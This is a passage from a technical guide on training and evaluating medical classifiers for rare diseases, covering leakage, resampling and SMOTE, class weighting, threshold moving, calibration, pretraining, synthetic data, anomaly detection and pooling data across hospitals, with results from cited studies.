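| Oversampling before the split | More rare test records than the dataset has rare patients; oversampling far ahead of undersampling |
| Feature selection on all patients | High scores with many features and few patients, even on shuffled diagnoses |
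| Settings chosen on the scored folds | A lower score on patients held back from tuning |
| Inputs that record the answer | One input carries most of the weight |

Demircioğlu discusses a thyroid cancer study of 9,738 patients, 212 of whom had cancer that had spread to the lungs. The team resampled the data before splitting it and reported an AUROC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. The lower figure is probably closer to the classifier's true performance.

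Developers can test their code by shuffling the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's records together, and rerunning everything from the first step. The score should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something is leaking. Tampu and colleagues tried random labels on their OCT collections, and only the one with 92% overlap gave a suspicious result (a *p*-value of 0.071), so they regard the check as promising but unproven. Shuffling can't expose an input that records the diagnosis, because it breaks the link between that input and the diagnosis.

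Readers without the code can still check whether the reported scores are possible for the stated numbers of patients. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops such checks and uses the preterm data as an example. With four test patients in the rare class, a sensitivity of 93% is impossible, so a paper that reports it must have counted something other than patients.

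### Why small studies tend to report higher accuracy

A small study can overstate accuracy even when no answers leak into the test. Suppose many teams build classifiers that are all truly 75% accurate, and only those that score at least 80% get published. With 30 test patients, about 35% of the teams will reach 80% by luck, and their average published accuracy will be 83%. With 1,000 test patients, only about one team in 10,000 will reach 80%.

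Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, warned brain-imaging researchers that with 100 samples, the error bars on a cross-validated accuracy are about ten percentage points either way. Researchers often miss this because they judge the uncertainty from the variation in scores between folds, which makes it look much smaller. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the models share three quarters of their training patients, and all the folds come from the same small sample, so the scores can be close to one another and all far from the true accuracy. *Validating the Validation* (2019) repeated the simulations for the AUROC and found the estimated error bars too narrow there as well, even on well-behaved artificial data with equal folds and only mild imbalance.

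Tuning a model on the same folds used to score it inflates the score beyond the luck of the split. In the 2026 radiomics comparison, this ordinary form of cross-validation overestimated performance more on the smaller datasets. Demircioğlu cites simulations by Vabalas and colleagues in which the overestimate shrank as samples grew but was still noticeable with more than 1,000. Nested cross-validation corrects the bias from tuning, but not the bias that arises when teams with unlucky splits never publish. A model with an impressive score in a small study therefore needs testing on a second group of patients before anyone relies on it.

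## Training on uneven data: resampling, weighting and moving the threshold

After setting aside the test patients, the developers of the invented classifier have 800 people left to train on: 720 healthy, 64 with the more common disease and 16 with the rare one. For patient records in tables, the usual advice to balance these numbers before training is mostly wrong. Balancing does roughly what lowering the decision threshold would do, but it also tends to make the predicted probabilities far too high. The method most often recommended is SMOTE, from 2002, which Intharah and colleagues found cited in 34,416 later works. There is less evidence for images and text, and it is somewhat more favorable to balancing.

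### Changing who is in the training data

Random undersampling keeps all 16 patients with the rare disease, picks 16 people at random from each of the other two groups, and discards everyone else. The classifier then learns from 48 people instead of 800.

Random oversampling draws patients with replacement from each smaller group until every group has 720 members. Each rare-disease patient then appears 45 times on average. This keeps every patient in the data, but a flexible model can memorise the copies.

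SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new patients instead of copies. For a patient *x_i* with the rare disease, it finds the five most similar patients with the same disease, picks one of them, *x_j*, at random, and places a new patient somewhere on the straight line between the two:

*x_new* = *x_i* + *λ* (*x_j* − *x_i*), where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose one patient has a haemoglobin of 90 and a platelet count of 100, and a similar patient has 110 and 180. If *λ* comes out as 0.25, the new patient has a haemoglobin of 90 + 0.25 × 20 = 95 and a platelet count of 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 120. The algorithm repeats this until the classes are equal in size.

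The formula works on any numbers, including ones where a halfway value makes no sense. If the first patient is a man, coded 0, and the second a woman, coded 1, the new patient has a sex of 0.25 unless the software rounds it. Subtypes cause a worse problem. If the label "thyroid disease" covers both underactive and overactive thyroids, a point midway between two patients can have normal hormone levels, and SMOTE will label it as diseased. With only 16 cases, five neighbours are a third of the other patients in the class, so SMOTE will often pair unlike patients. It also needs at least six cases to find five neighbours. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, it could not run on four of 110 datasets because their training folds held five cases or fewer.

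Synthetic records made by SMOTE aren't anonymous. SMOTE places them on straight lines between real patients' records, and Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that uses those lines to recover real records from a purely synthetic dataset. It recovered 85% of the real rare-class records on average, and every record it recovered was real.

All three methods belong inside the training data, after the split, or copies of test patients leak into training.

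### Changing the penalty for a mistake

Class weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies each patient's loss by a number that is larger for smaller classes. The standard weight is the total number of patients divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of the patient's class. For the invented data, the weight is 800 / (3 × 720) = 0.37 for a healthy person, 4.2 for the more common disease and 16.7 for the rare one, which gives each class the same total weight. A rare-disease patient therefore counts 45 times as much as a healthy one. Including 45 copies of that patient would have the same effect on the average loss, so weighting and oversampling are nearly the same method.

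Researchers who train deep networks on long-tailed data have developed gentler versions:

- One treats each additional patient in a class as adding less information than the last. With a common form of the formula, (1 − 0.999^*n*) / 0.001, the 720 healthy people count as 513 and the 16 patients as 15.9, which reduces the weight ratio from 45 to 32.
- Focal loss multiplies each patient's loss by (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability that the model gives the correct class. An easy patient with *q* = 0.9 keeps 1% of the loss, and a hard one with *q* = 0.1 keeps 81%.
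- Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's share to the model's raw scores during training and leaves it out afterwards. The model has to raise its own score for the rare class to make up the difference.
- Two-stage training teaches the network on the natural proportions and then retrains only its last layer on balanced samples. Its inventors report that this works better than balancing from the start.

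A network can also train directly on a smoothed version of the F1 score.

### Training normally and moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is to train on the data as they are and change only the rule that turns probabilities into a diagnosis. With two classes, that means lowering the threshold below 50%. With more than two, developers can divide each probability by the class's share of the training data and choose the largest result.

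Suppose the invented classifier gives a patient a 70% probability of being healthy, 18% of having the more common disease and 12% of having the rare one. The ordinary rule chooses "healthy". Dividing each probability by its class's share (90%, 8% and 2%) gives 0.78, 2.25 and 6.0, so the new rule chooses the rare disease. Rescaled to add to 100%, these become 9%, 25% and 66%, which are the probabilities that an ideal model trained on balanced classes would give the same patient.

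Setting the threshold by the class shares is only one option, and it ignores how much harm each kind of error does. If doctors can say how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case, the threshold can be calculated from that number, as with the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours.

### Why the order of the patients stays the same

For one disease, an ideal classifier's output has two parts:

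odds of disease = *π* / (1 − *π*) × likelihood ratio

where *π* is the disease's share of the training data and the likelihood ratio is how many times more typical the patient's results are of the disease than of its absence. Random resampling and class weights change *π*, which is the same for everyone, so they multiply every patient's odds by the same number. Nobody overtakes anybody else. The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, and so it stays the same.

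After 1:1 balancing, a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. A model trained on the original data gives the same patient a probability equal to the prevalence, *π*. Training on balanced data with a 50% threshold therefore selects the same patients as training on the original data with a threshold of *π*.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for most of the later clinical criticism of resampling. The study fitted logistic regressions with three predictors to data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE or no correction. Without correction and with a 50% threshold, sensitivity was about 30% and specificity was 96%. Resampling raised sensitivity to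 about 70% and lowered specificity to about 76%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, had about the same effect.

Balancing also sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases without anyone choosing it. A threshold of 19.2% means accepting about four needless referrals for each cancer found. For a disease that 2% of patients have, balancing means accepting 49 false alarms for each case found. That may be reasonable if a positive result leads to a cheap blood test, but not if it leads to surgery.

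This argument applies to an ideal classifier with plenty of data. With a real classifier, resampling can somewhat improve or worsen how well it ranks patients. Undersampling can hurt because it discards information. In one simulation setting used by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, it left 25 people with the disease and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge. Oversampling might help a deep network because the network learns from small batches of patients, and if 2% of patients have the disease, about half of all batches of 32 contain no cases.

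### What a stated 80% means after balancing

Although the order of the patients stays the same, their predicted probabilities change greatly. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and the developers balance the training data 1:1 by random undersampling. The true odds are then the stated odds divided by 19 (95/5). A stated 50% means odds of 1, and 1/19 corresponds to a probability of 5%. A stated 80% means odds of 4, and 4/19 corresponds to 17%, so about five in six patients with a stated probability of 80% don't have the disease.

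| Probability stated after 1:1 balancing | True probability at 20% prevalence | At 5% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% | 28% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% | 67% |

These errors lead to bad decisions whenever doctors choose the threshold themselves. In the ovarian example, referring women whenever a resampled model put their risk at 30% or more would have been worse than referring nobody, on a measure that weighs cancers found against needless referrals.

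The remedy for random resampling is to multiply the odds back:

true odds = stated odds × [*π* / (1 − *π*)] / [*π′* / (1 − *π′*)]

where *π* is the true prevalence and *π′* is the disease's share of the training data after resampling. At 1:1, the second bracket is 1. The correction needs no extra patients, which matters when a disease has so few, and it keeps everyone in the same order. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on patients from a large stroke trial. It generally gave much better calibrated predictions than leaving the resampled model uncorrected, at the same AUROC.

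### Why the correction fails for SMOTE

The odds correction is exact only if resampling changes the proportion of sick patients but not the distribution of their measurements. Random undersampling meets this condition. SMOTE does not, because it creates each synthetic patient by interpolating between two real ones. If it paired sick patients at random instead of pairing each with one of its five nearest neighbours, the synthetic patients would have only two thirds of the real patients' variance in every measurement. The classifier then learns likelihood ratios for an artificial, less varied group of sick patients. The resulting error differs from patient to patient, so no single factor can correct it.

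Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried the correction on gradient boosting models (many small decision trees, each correcting the last) after SMOTE. The correction did not improve calibration. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across ten probability bands, went from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu hypothesizes that this is because SMOTE changed the shape of the disease class.

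In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) took ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and trained each model on the original data and again after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, always to a 1:1 class ratio. They report the calibration intercept, which is how far the predictions have to move on the log-odds scale to be right on average. Zero is perfect, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. If balancing changes only the prevalence, the intercept should be close to ln(*π* / (1 − *π*)), shown in the "expected" column below.

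| Task and model | Prevalence | Expected | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death from sepsis, gradient boosting on three inputs | 7.4% | −2.53 | −2.54 | −2.53 | −2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
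| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

(The sepsis model predicted survival, so its signs are reversed here to give the risk of death.)

Undersampling produces nearly the expected shift in every row. SMOTE does so for the logistic regression and for the sepsis model, which used only each patient's age, sex and number of sepsis episodes. In the intensive care model, which has many inputs, SMOTE produced only about an eighth of the expected shift, probably because a flexible model can isolate the synthetic patients in small regions and still give real new patients low probabilities. For that model, the odds correction would divide every patient's odds by 21 when dividing by 1.4 was enough, making the predicted risks far too low. Plain oversampling has the same problem in the intensive care model, so the correction is only really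 safe after undersampling.

### What the large comparisons found

Andersen and colleagues found that resampling brought almost no gain in how well models ranked patients. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left XGBoost's AUROC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, whereas predicting a 4% risk for every participant would have scored 0.038.

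Their one real gain in AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. That dataset has 3.7 million readings, about 68,000 of them low, so plenty of data remained even after most of the normal readings were discarded. The forest trained without undersampling also had a calibration slope of 0.11, a sign of extreme overfitting, and better settings might have raised its AUROC just as much. Even in this case, undersampling worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118 and lowered the AUPRC.

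One of the ten comparisons is uninformative because the "original" model for cardiovascular death, which was supposed to be uncorrected, had probably been trained with class weights. Its Brier score was 0.201, although giving everyone the average risk would have scored about 0.03, and its intercept of −3.30 is roughly what 1:1 balancing produces.

Intharah and colleagues ran a broader benchmark of mostly small public tables, many of them not medical. SMOTE and no resampling went head to head in 636 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm:

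| Measure | Share of comparisons in which SMOTE won |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |
| Brier score | 26.1% at most |

G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, is the most common measure in research on SMOTE. In the ovarian example, the uncorrected model's G-mean is about 0.55 at a 50% threshold. Either resampling or lowering the threshold raises it to about 0.74. A researcher who reports only G-mean will therefore conclude that SMOTE works, but can't tell whether the classifier got any better at recognising the disease.

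If SMOTE only moved the threshold, choosing a threshold directly should work at least as well. With random forests and gradient boosting, a threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE in G-mean by about 0.04, probably because SMOTE produces only part of the needed shift in these models, as it did in the intensive care data. Class weights were indistinguishable from SMOTE with both algorithms. Ten simple methods from the SMOTE family, including SMOTE itself, performed almost the same, with median differences in AUROC and AUPRC of at most 0.002.

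The best evidence for oversampling comes from weaker algorithms. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include a strong ensemble such as gradient boosting. A single tree gives only a few distinct scores, so resampling has more room to change how it ranks patients. Developers can also use a better algorithm instead.

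Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, disagree in part. They compared methods on deaths in intensive care (a table), sentences that do or don't describe a drug's side effects, and bone X-rays. For every method they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data, so a shifted threshold can't explain their differences. The F1 scores for the first two tasks were:

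| Model | No correction | Oversampling | Class weights | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (table) | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.591 |
| Random forest (table) | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.650 |
| Neural network (table) | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.705 | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| BiLSTM, trained from scratch (text) | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.551 | 0.449 | – |
| BERT, pretrained (text) | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.720 | – |

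Undersampling reduced performance in every row, and SMOTE did so for all the tabular models. Oversampling and weighting helped some of the stronger models, but most of the gains were smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The largest gain was 0.037, for BERT with oversampling, and the standard deviation among runs was about 0.03 with or without oversampling. Oversampling also lowered BERT's AUPRC from 0.800 to 0.783, so it improved the yes-or-no classifications but not the ranking. On the X-rays, the best gains in F1 were 0.005 and 0.008.

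Chen and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Andersen and colleagues, who measured ranking and calibration and tested no images or text. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration. Class weights look like the safest method to try on a large pretrained network, since they slightly raised both BERT's F1 and its AUPRC (to 0.810).

### Whether recalibration can repair the damage

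Recalibration fits a curve that converts a model's scores into observed frequencies, using patients the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never goes down.

Liu tested resampling and class weighting with random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, one of them medical. The average calibration error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. After SMOTE, Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.021 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. Liu concludes that SMOTE harms calibration slightly, that undersampling harms it seriously, and that one recalibration step repairs the damage.

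This claim is fair for SMOTE, with some reservations, but untested for undersampling, because Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without resampling, and gradient boosting was already poorly calibrated on the untouched data (0.082, against 0.023 for random forests). Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting boosting's own miscalibration rather than the effects of SMOTE. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling.

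Liu's explanation for the worst undersampling result also seems doubtful. In a dataset with 34 cases among 2,417 records, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to training on only about 50 records, because a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But undersampling itself produces a balanced random sample, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed prevalence. The changed prevalence is enough by itself to produce an error this large. A model that had learned nothing from balanced data would give everyone a 50% risk, and with a true prevalence of 1.4% its calibration error would be 0.486.

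Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, reached a more negative conclusion. They simulated 18 situations in which 2%, 20% or 50% of patients had the outcome and the sample was half, equal to or twice the size the standard formula requires. They trained six kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, without correction and after undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, or SMOTE followed by a step that removes records whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class. In every situation, the uncorrected models were calibrated as well as the corrected ones or better, and recalibration did not always fix poor calibration in the corrected models.

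The two studies probably differ because their recalibration methods could correct different errors. Carriero's team continued the work of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, with two of the same authors. That earlier study had recalibrated by shifting everyone's log-odds by the same amount, which worked well for logistic regression and brought the intercepts back to nearly zero. A uniform shift cannot help when the predictions are also too extreme. Platt scaling can correct that, and isotonic regression can correct less regular distortions. The earlier study also fitted its shift on the original training patients, and a random forest's predictions for patients it was trained on are much too confident to use for recalibration. Liu held back 30% of the training data for recalibration.

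Recalibration cannot repair a damaged ranking. Andersen and colleagues give the clearest example. They used AutoGluon, a program that trains many models and combines them, to detect undiagnosed diabetes. SMOTE lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73 and its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17. Platt scaling could restore the slope, but it would not correct the order in which the model ranks patients.

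Data for recalibration are also hardest to spare when imbalance is worst. Holding back 30% of the invented training data would leave about five patients with the rare disease for fitting the curve and 11 for training the model. It is better to fit the curve to cross-validated predictions for the training patients, since these cover all 16 cases.

### Choosing by data, model and use

The choice depends mainly on what the classifier has to deliver.

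| Use | Patient records in tables | Images, signals and text |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each patient | Train on the original proportions and check calibration | The same, and expect to recalibrate, because deep networks are often overconfident |
| A yes-or-no call | Train on the original proportions and set the threshold from the costs of errors | Compare plain training with class weights and oversampling, choosing a new threshold for each |
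| A ranked list | Use a strong algorithm without resampling, with class weights as an alternative to test | Compare plain training with class weights by AUPRC, over several runs |

Resampling has almost no benefit when a doctor will see the probability. Undersampling can still be reasonable if the dataset is too large for the available computers and the rare class has many thousands of cases, as with the blood sugar readings. The developers should then apply the odds correction before anyone uses the output.

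A yes-or-no threshold based on the relative harms of false positives and false negatives needs trustworthy probabilities, and one tuned on data needs enough cases. With 16 cases, a single patient changes the measured sensitivity by about six percentage points, so a tuned threshold depends partly on chance. In an extreme example, the tuned thresholds in CODE-II missed every true case of three rare labels. It helps to choose the threshold from the cross-validated predictions of all training patients, as Intharah and colleagues did in their benchmark.

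Ranking patients, for example to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, requires neither a threshold nor calibration. Resampling does the least harm in this use, but it is only worthwhile if it improves the ranking, which it rarely does on tabular data. A comparison of models trained with and without resampling should use test data in their natural class proportions and a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

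The effect of balancing also depends on the algorithm. With logistic regression, every kind of balancing, including class weights, tends to shift the probabilities by the full amount. Liu recommends weights for calibrated probabilities because they barely affected the tree ensembles, but this advice doesn't apply to logistic regression. With a single decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method, oversampling may well improve the classifications, though a random forest or gradient boosting is usually a better choice. In a test by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE worsened both the ranking and the calibration of a pretrained model for tabular data.

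There is much less evidence about classifiers that choose among several diseases. Of the 37 SMOTE-type methods that Intharah and colleagues analysed, 24 had been run only on two-class data, and nearly all the clinical studies above concern a single yes-or-no outcome. For deep networks with many rare classes, Intharah and colleagues cite a comparison in which weighting, resampling and other common techniques interfered with one another, making some combinations less accurate than simpler training. Developers combining several remedies should add them one at a time.

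In any of these cases, the minimum comparison is with a model trained on the unaltered data with a sensibly chosen threshold. Published studies usually omit this comparison. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full and found that 55 included a comparison with no resampling, and nine included one with class weights or a tuned threshold.

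## When there are too few patients to train on

If a dataset has only 5 to 50 patients with a disease, class weights and thresholds can only make better use of the data from those patients. To get much further, developers need information from other sources, such as other images, other hospitals or the medical literature, or they need to give the classifier an easier task. They also have to reserve some of the patients for testing. A method that trains without any rare-disease patients therefore has a practical advantage. If there are 20 such patients, for example, developers can test it on all of them instead of on four.

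### Starting from a pretrained model

A network that classifies skin photographs has to learn about edges, colours and textures before it can learn anything about dermatofibroma, and it can learn those from almost any pictures. Developers therefore take a network pretrained on a very large collection, remove its last layer, and use the rest to turn each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. They then train a new last layer on their own patients. They can also continue training the whole network in small steps, called fine-tuning, but with 16 patients the network will probably memorise them.

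Even the new last layer can be too large for 16 patients, since it has a parameter for every feature. A simpler method averages the features of the 16 patients into one typical profile, does the same for each other class, and assigns a new patient the diagnosis whose profile is nearest. This leaves almost nothing to overfit, although each number in the rare-disease profile is uncertain by about a quarter (1/√16) of the standard deviation between patients.

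Pretraining can improve a classifier more than any balancing method. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the pretrained text model BERT scored 0.18 higher in F1 than a network trained from scratch, nearly five times the gain BERT got from the best balancing method. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Pathologists can use models pretrained on microscope slides. *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology* (2025) presents one for the digestive tract alone, on the grounds that existing models are not yet reliable enough for specialised diagnoses in hospitals. It sets a standard for early cancer screening of near-perfect sensitivity with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

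Pretraining fails when the learned features don't capture the sign of the disease. If a network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a rare disease shows only in a faint pattern absent from those photographs, 20 patients will not be enough to train it to detect that pattern. Pretraining can also cause leakage, because a network pretrained on public medical images may already have trained on the developers' test set if that set is public too.

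Tables of blood tests are harder to pretrain on because every hospital's columns are different. TabPFN avoids this problem by using artificial data. The network was trained on a huge number of random tables, each with its own invented rule linking the columns to a label, to predict missing labels from the labelled rows. To classify a new patient, a developer supplies that patient's data together with the labelled patients' data, and the network returns a probability without further training. It has no medical knowledge and has only learned to favour the kinds of pattern that usually hold in new rows, which helps when thousands of patterns fit 16 patients equally well.

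Intharah and colleagues reran part of their benchmark with TabPFN. Without resampling, it ranked cases better than random forests and gradient boosting did, and SMOTE made its ranking worse. Most of the tables in that rerun are small, and many have nothing to do with medicine. TabPFN may lose its lead on larger datasets, since XGBoost beat it in Brima and Atemkeng's study of intensive care stays. When a table has only 20 patients with the disease, TabPFN is probably the first model to try, because it has few settings to tune and so doesn't need inner folds with two or three cases each.

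### Generating synthetic patients

SMOTE creates synthetic patients at points on the lines between real ones. More complex generators try to learn the whole distribution of the data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains one network to turn each patient's record into a point in an abstract space and another to turn points back into records. Random points can then be turned into new patient records. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to generate patient records and a second to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. CTGAN is a GAN designed for tabular data.

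Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, tested both on the records of 5,831 people from a rural part of Korea. Doctors had diagnosed a stroke in 48 of them. In ten-fold cross-validation, that leaves about 43 stroke patients for training and five for testing in each round.

Classifiers trained only on the real records detected none of the stroke patients, while those trained on CTGAN's output detected some but had lower overall accuracy. The stroke results were unstable, as expected with only five stroke patients in the test set, each of whom accounted for 20 percentage points of sensitivity. Kim and colleagues also added synthetic patients with the disease to the real training data in three increasing amounts, but adding more did not consistently improve detection.

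Only 0.8% of these people had had a stroke, and a well-calibrated model would rarely estimate anyone's probability of stroke at above 50% from age, sex and blood tests. If the classifiers used the ordinary 50% threshold, a sensitivity of zero is about what we should expect. Lowering the threshold, like using CTGAN, finds more patients and reduces accuracy, so a fair comparison for CTGAN would be a classifier trained on the real records with a threshold near 1%.

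The generators also did not reproduce the real data very closely. Kim and colleagues compared the correlations between variables in the real and synthetic records and found that, on average, the VAE's were off by about 0.21 and CTGAN's by about 0.33. Errors that large could easily remove a real link between two blood tests or create a false one. CTGAN matched the real correlations less closely than the VAE but had better detection of rare outcomes, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

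A generator of synthetic patients trained on 16 real ones can only recombine what those 16 showed. If none of them has an unusual form of the disease, the generator can make 10,000 more patients without producing a case of it. The average haemoglobin of the 10,000 will be very close to the average of the original 16, which typically differs from the true average by a quarter of the standard deviation between patients. A developer who treated the synthetic patients as real would estimate that error as a hundredth of the standard deviation.

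A generator can add new information only if it also learned from other data, such as images of many other skin diseases. Using it is then another form of pretraining, with the same weaknesses. Synthetic records may also help hospitals share data. In the Korean study, attempts to work out whether a given person was in the training data did hardly better than guessing, although some records were more at risk than others. The test set should contain only real patients.

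### Learning what normal looks like

Anomaly detection avoids the shortage of patients by training a model only on normal examples. The model then scores how much each new case differs from them. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) recommends this approach when normal data are plentiful and lesions are extremely rare or entirely new. It adds that scores for each small patch of an image can show a pathologist where to look.

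A typical setup uses no data from patients with the rare disease. Software cuts a slide into small tiles, and a pretrained network turns each tile into features. The model stores the features of normal tiles and measures the distance from each new tile to its nearest stored neighbours. The developers set the alarm threshold on held-back normal slides, for example so that 5% of them raise an alarm.

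Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, summarizes a study in which Dippel and colleagues tested several models on biopsies of the digestive tract. The best model was highly accurate at detecting cancers it had not been trained on, but it missed some subtle changes in the tissue.

A method that measures distance from normal would be expected to miss subtle changes. *Computational Pathology* (2023), a survey, points out that most diseases are extensions of healthy tissue rather than separate from it. It also states the method's assumption that if a model has been trained on enough variety of healthy tissue, anything it flags as anomalous must be diseased. In practice, the model can also flag a fold in the tissue, a new staining batch or an unusually old patient.

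Small lesions are also hard to detect. *Learning image representations for anomaly detection* (2022) describes a system that looks for tissue damage from experimental drugs. It reliably detects conditions that spread through the tissue, such as fatty liver disease, but may miss a change that appears in only one or a few tiles. Suppose a slide has 2,000 tiles and the model wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, or about 20. Fatty liver would add hundreds of flagged tiles. A tiny tumour might raise the count from 20 to 25, which is well within the variation between healthy slides. Scoring each slide by its most unusual tile would catch more tumours, but it would also flag more healthy slides because of folds or specks of dust.

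Someone has to check the patients the detector flags. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the rare disease, and the detector flags 16 of them along with 5% of the other 980, about 65 patients will need checking and one in four of those will have the disease. The detector also can't identify which disease a patient has, and it will flag the 80 patients with the more common disease unless the developers include that disease in what counts as normal. The drug-damage system can't use abnormal examples to improve, so the 20 known cases can only be used to test it.

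### Pooling patients across hospitals

If ten hospitals with five patients each pool their data, they have 50 patients to train on. By the earlier formula, this cuts the uncertainty about how much the disease shifts a blood value from about 0.45 standard deviations to 0.14. Unlike synthetic data, pooling can also add forms of the disease that are missing from a single hospital's data.

Where privacy law prevents hospitals from sharing patient records, they can use federated learning. A coordinating server sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients for a while and returns only the updated parameters. The server averages these, usually weighting each hospital by its number of patients, and sends the result out for another round.

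Federated learning suits rare diseases less well than it seems to. A hospital with no cases trains its copy of the model towards never predicting the disease, and the effect grows the longer it trains alone between rounds of averaging. If that hospital has 9,000 patients and a specialist centre has 1,000, including all 20 cases, the hospital's model gets nine times the weight of the centre's in the average. Shorter rounds reduce this drift but require more communication. The updates that hospitals share can also reveal information about individual patients, especially when a hospital has only one or two cases.

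With a pretrained network, hospitals can share much less. Each one computes the average features of its rare-disease patients and sends that average with the number of patients. Averaging these results, weighted by patient count, gives exactly the profile that a single pooled dataset would have produced. A hospital with only one patient would have to be excluded, because its average would be that patient's own features.

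Both kinds of pooling require the label to mean the same thing everywhere, but Guo and colleagues found that diagnosis codes did not. Pooling can also mislead if, for example, 40 of 50 cases come from one specialist centre and most of the healthy people come from elsewhere, because the classifier can then score well by recognising that centre's scanner. The simplest protection is to take cases and non-cases from the same hospitals, in similar proportions, even if this means leaving out most of the healthy records.

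### Merging classes

If two diseases lead to the same next step, the classifier may not need to tell them apart. In the invented test set of 200 patients, merging the rare disease with the more common one gives a class of 20. The classifier labelled 15 of those 20 as having one of the two diseases, so its sensitivity for the merged class is 75%, and its specificity is still 97.8%. Balanced accuracy rises from 65.9% to 86.4%, although the classifier's output has not changed for any patient.

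The improved score mostly reflects an easier task. Two of the four rare-disease patients are still sent home as healthy, which the merged figure doesn't show. Merging helps patients only if retraining on the combined class helps the model learn features the diseases share, or if a doctor given the result "either disease" orders the test that distinguishes them. The developers can check by still counting results for the rare disease separately.

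### Referring patients instead of diagnosing them

A classifier can also be set to refer some patients to a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. The obvious rule is to refer every patient whose highest predicted probability is below a threshold such as 80%. This works poorly for rare diseases because the model has learned that they are rare. It may give a patient with a rare disease a 95% probability of being healthy, so the patient is not referred. Accuracy among the remaining patients goes up under this rule, mainly because the difficult patients are no longer counted.

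A better rule is to refer anyone whose probability of the rare disease is above a low threshold. This is the same as moving the threshold, except that a positive result leads to a doctor's assessment instead of a diagnosis. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, if the classifier's scores follow bell curves and its AUROC is 0.86.

| Patients referred | Rare-disease patients among them | Referrals per case found | Rare-disease patients not referred |
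|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 58 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 110 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 211 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| 311 | 17 | 19 | 3 |

Referring 110 people lowers the risk among everyone else from 2% to 0.9%. The last step in the table adds 100 referrals and finds about two more patients. That may be acceptable if the assessment is a blood test, but usually not if it is a biopsy. The benefit also depends on how many of the referred patients the doctors diagnose, since they will miss some.

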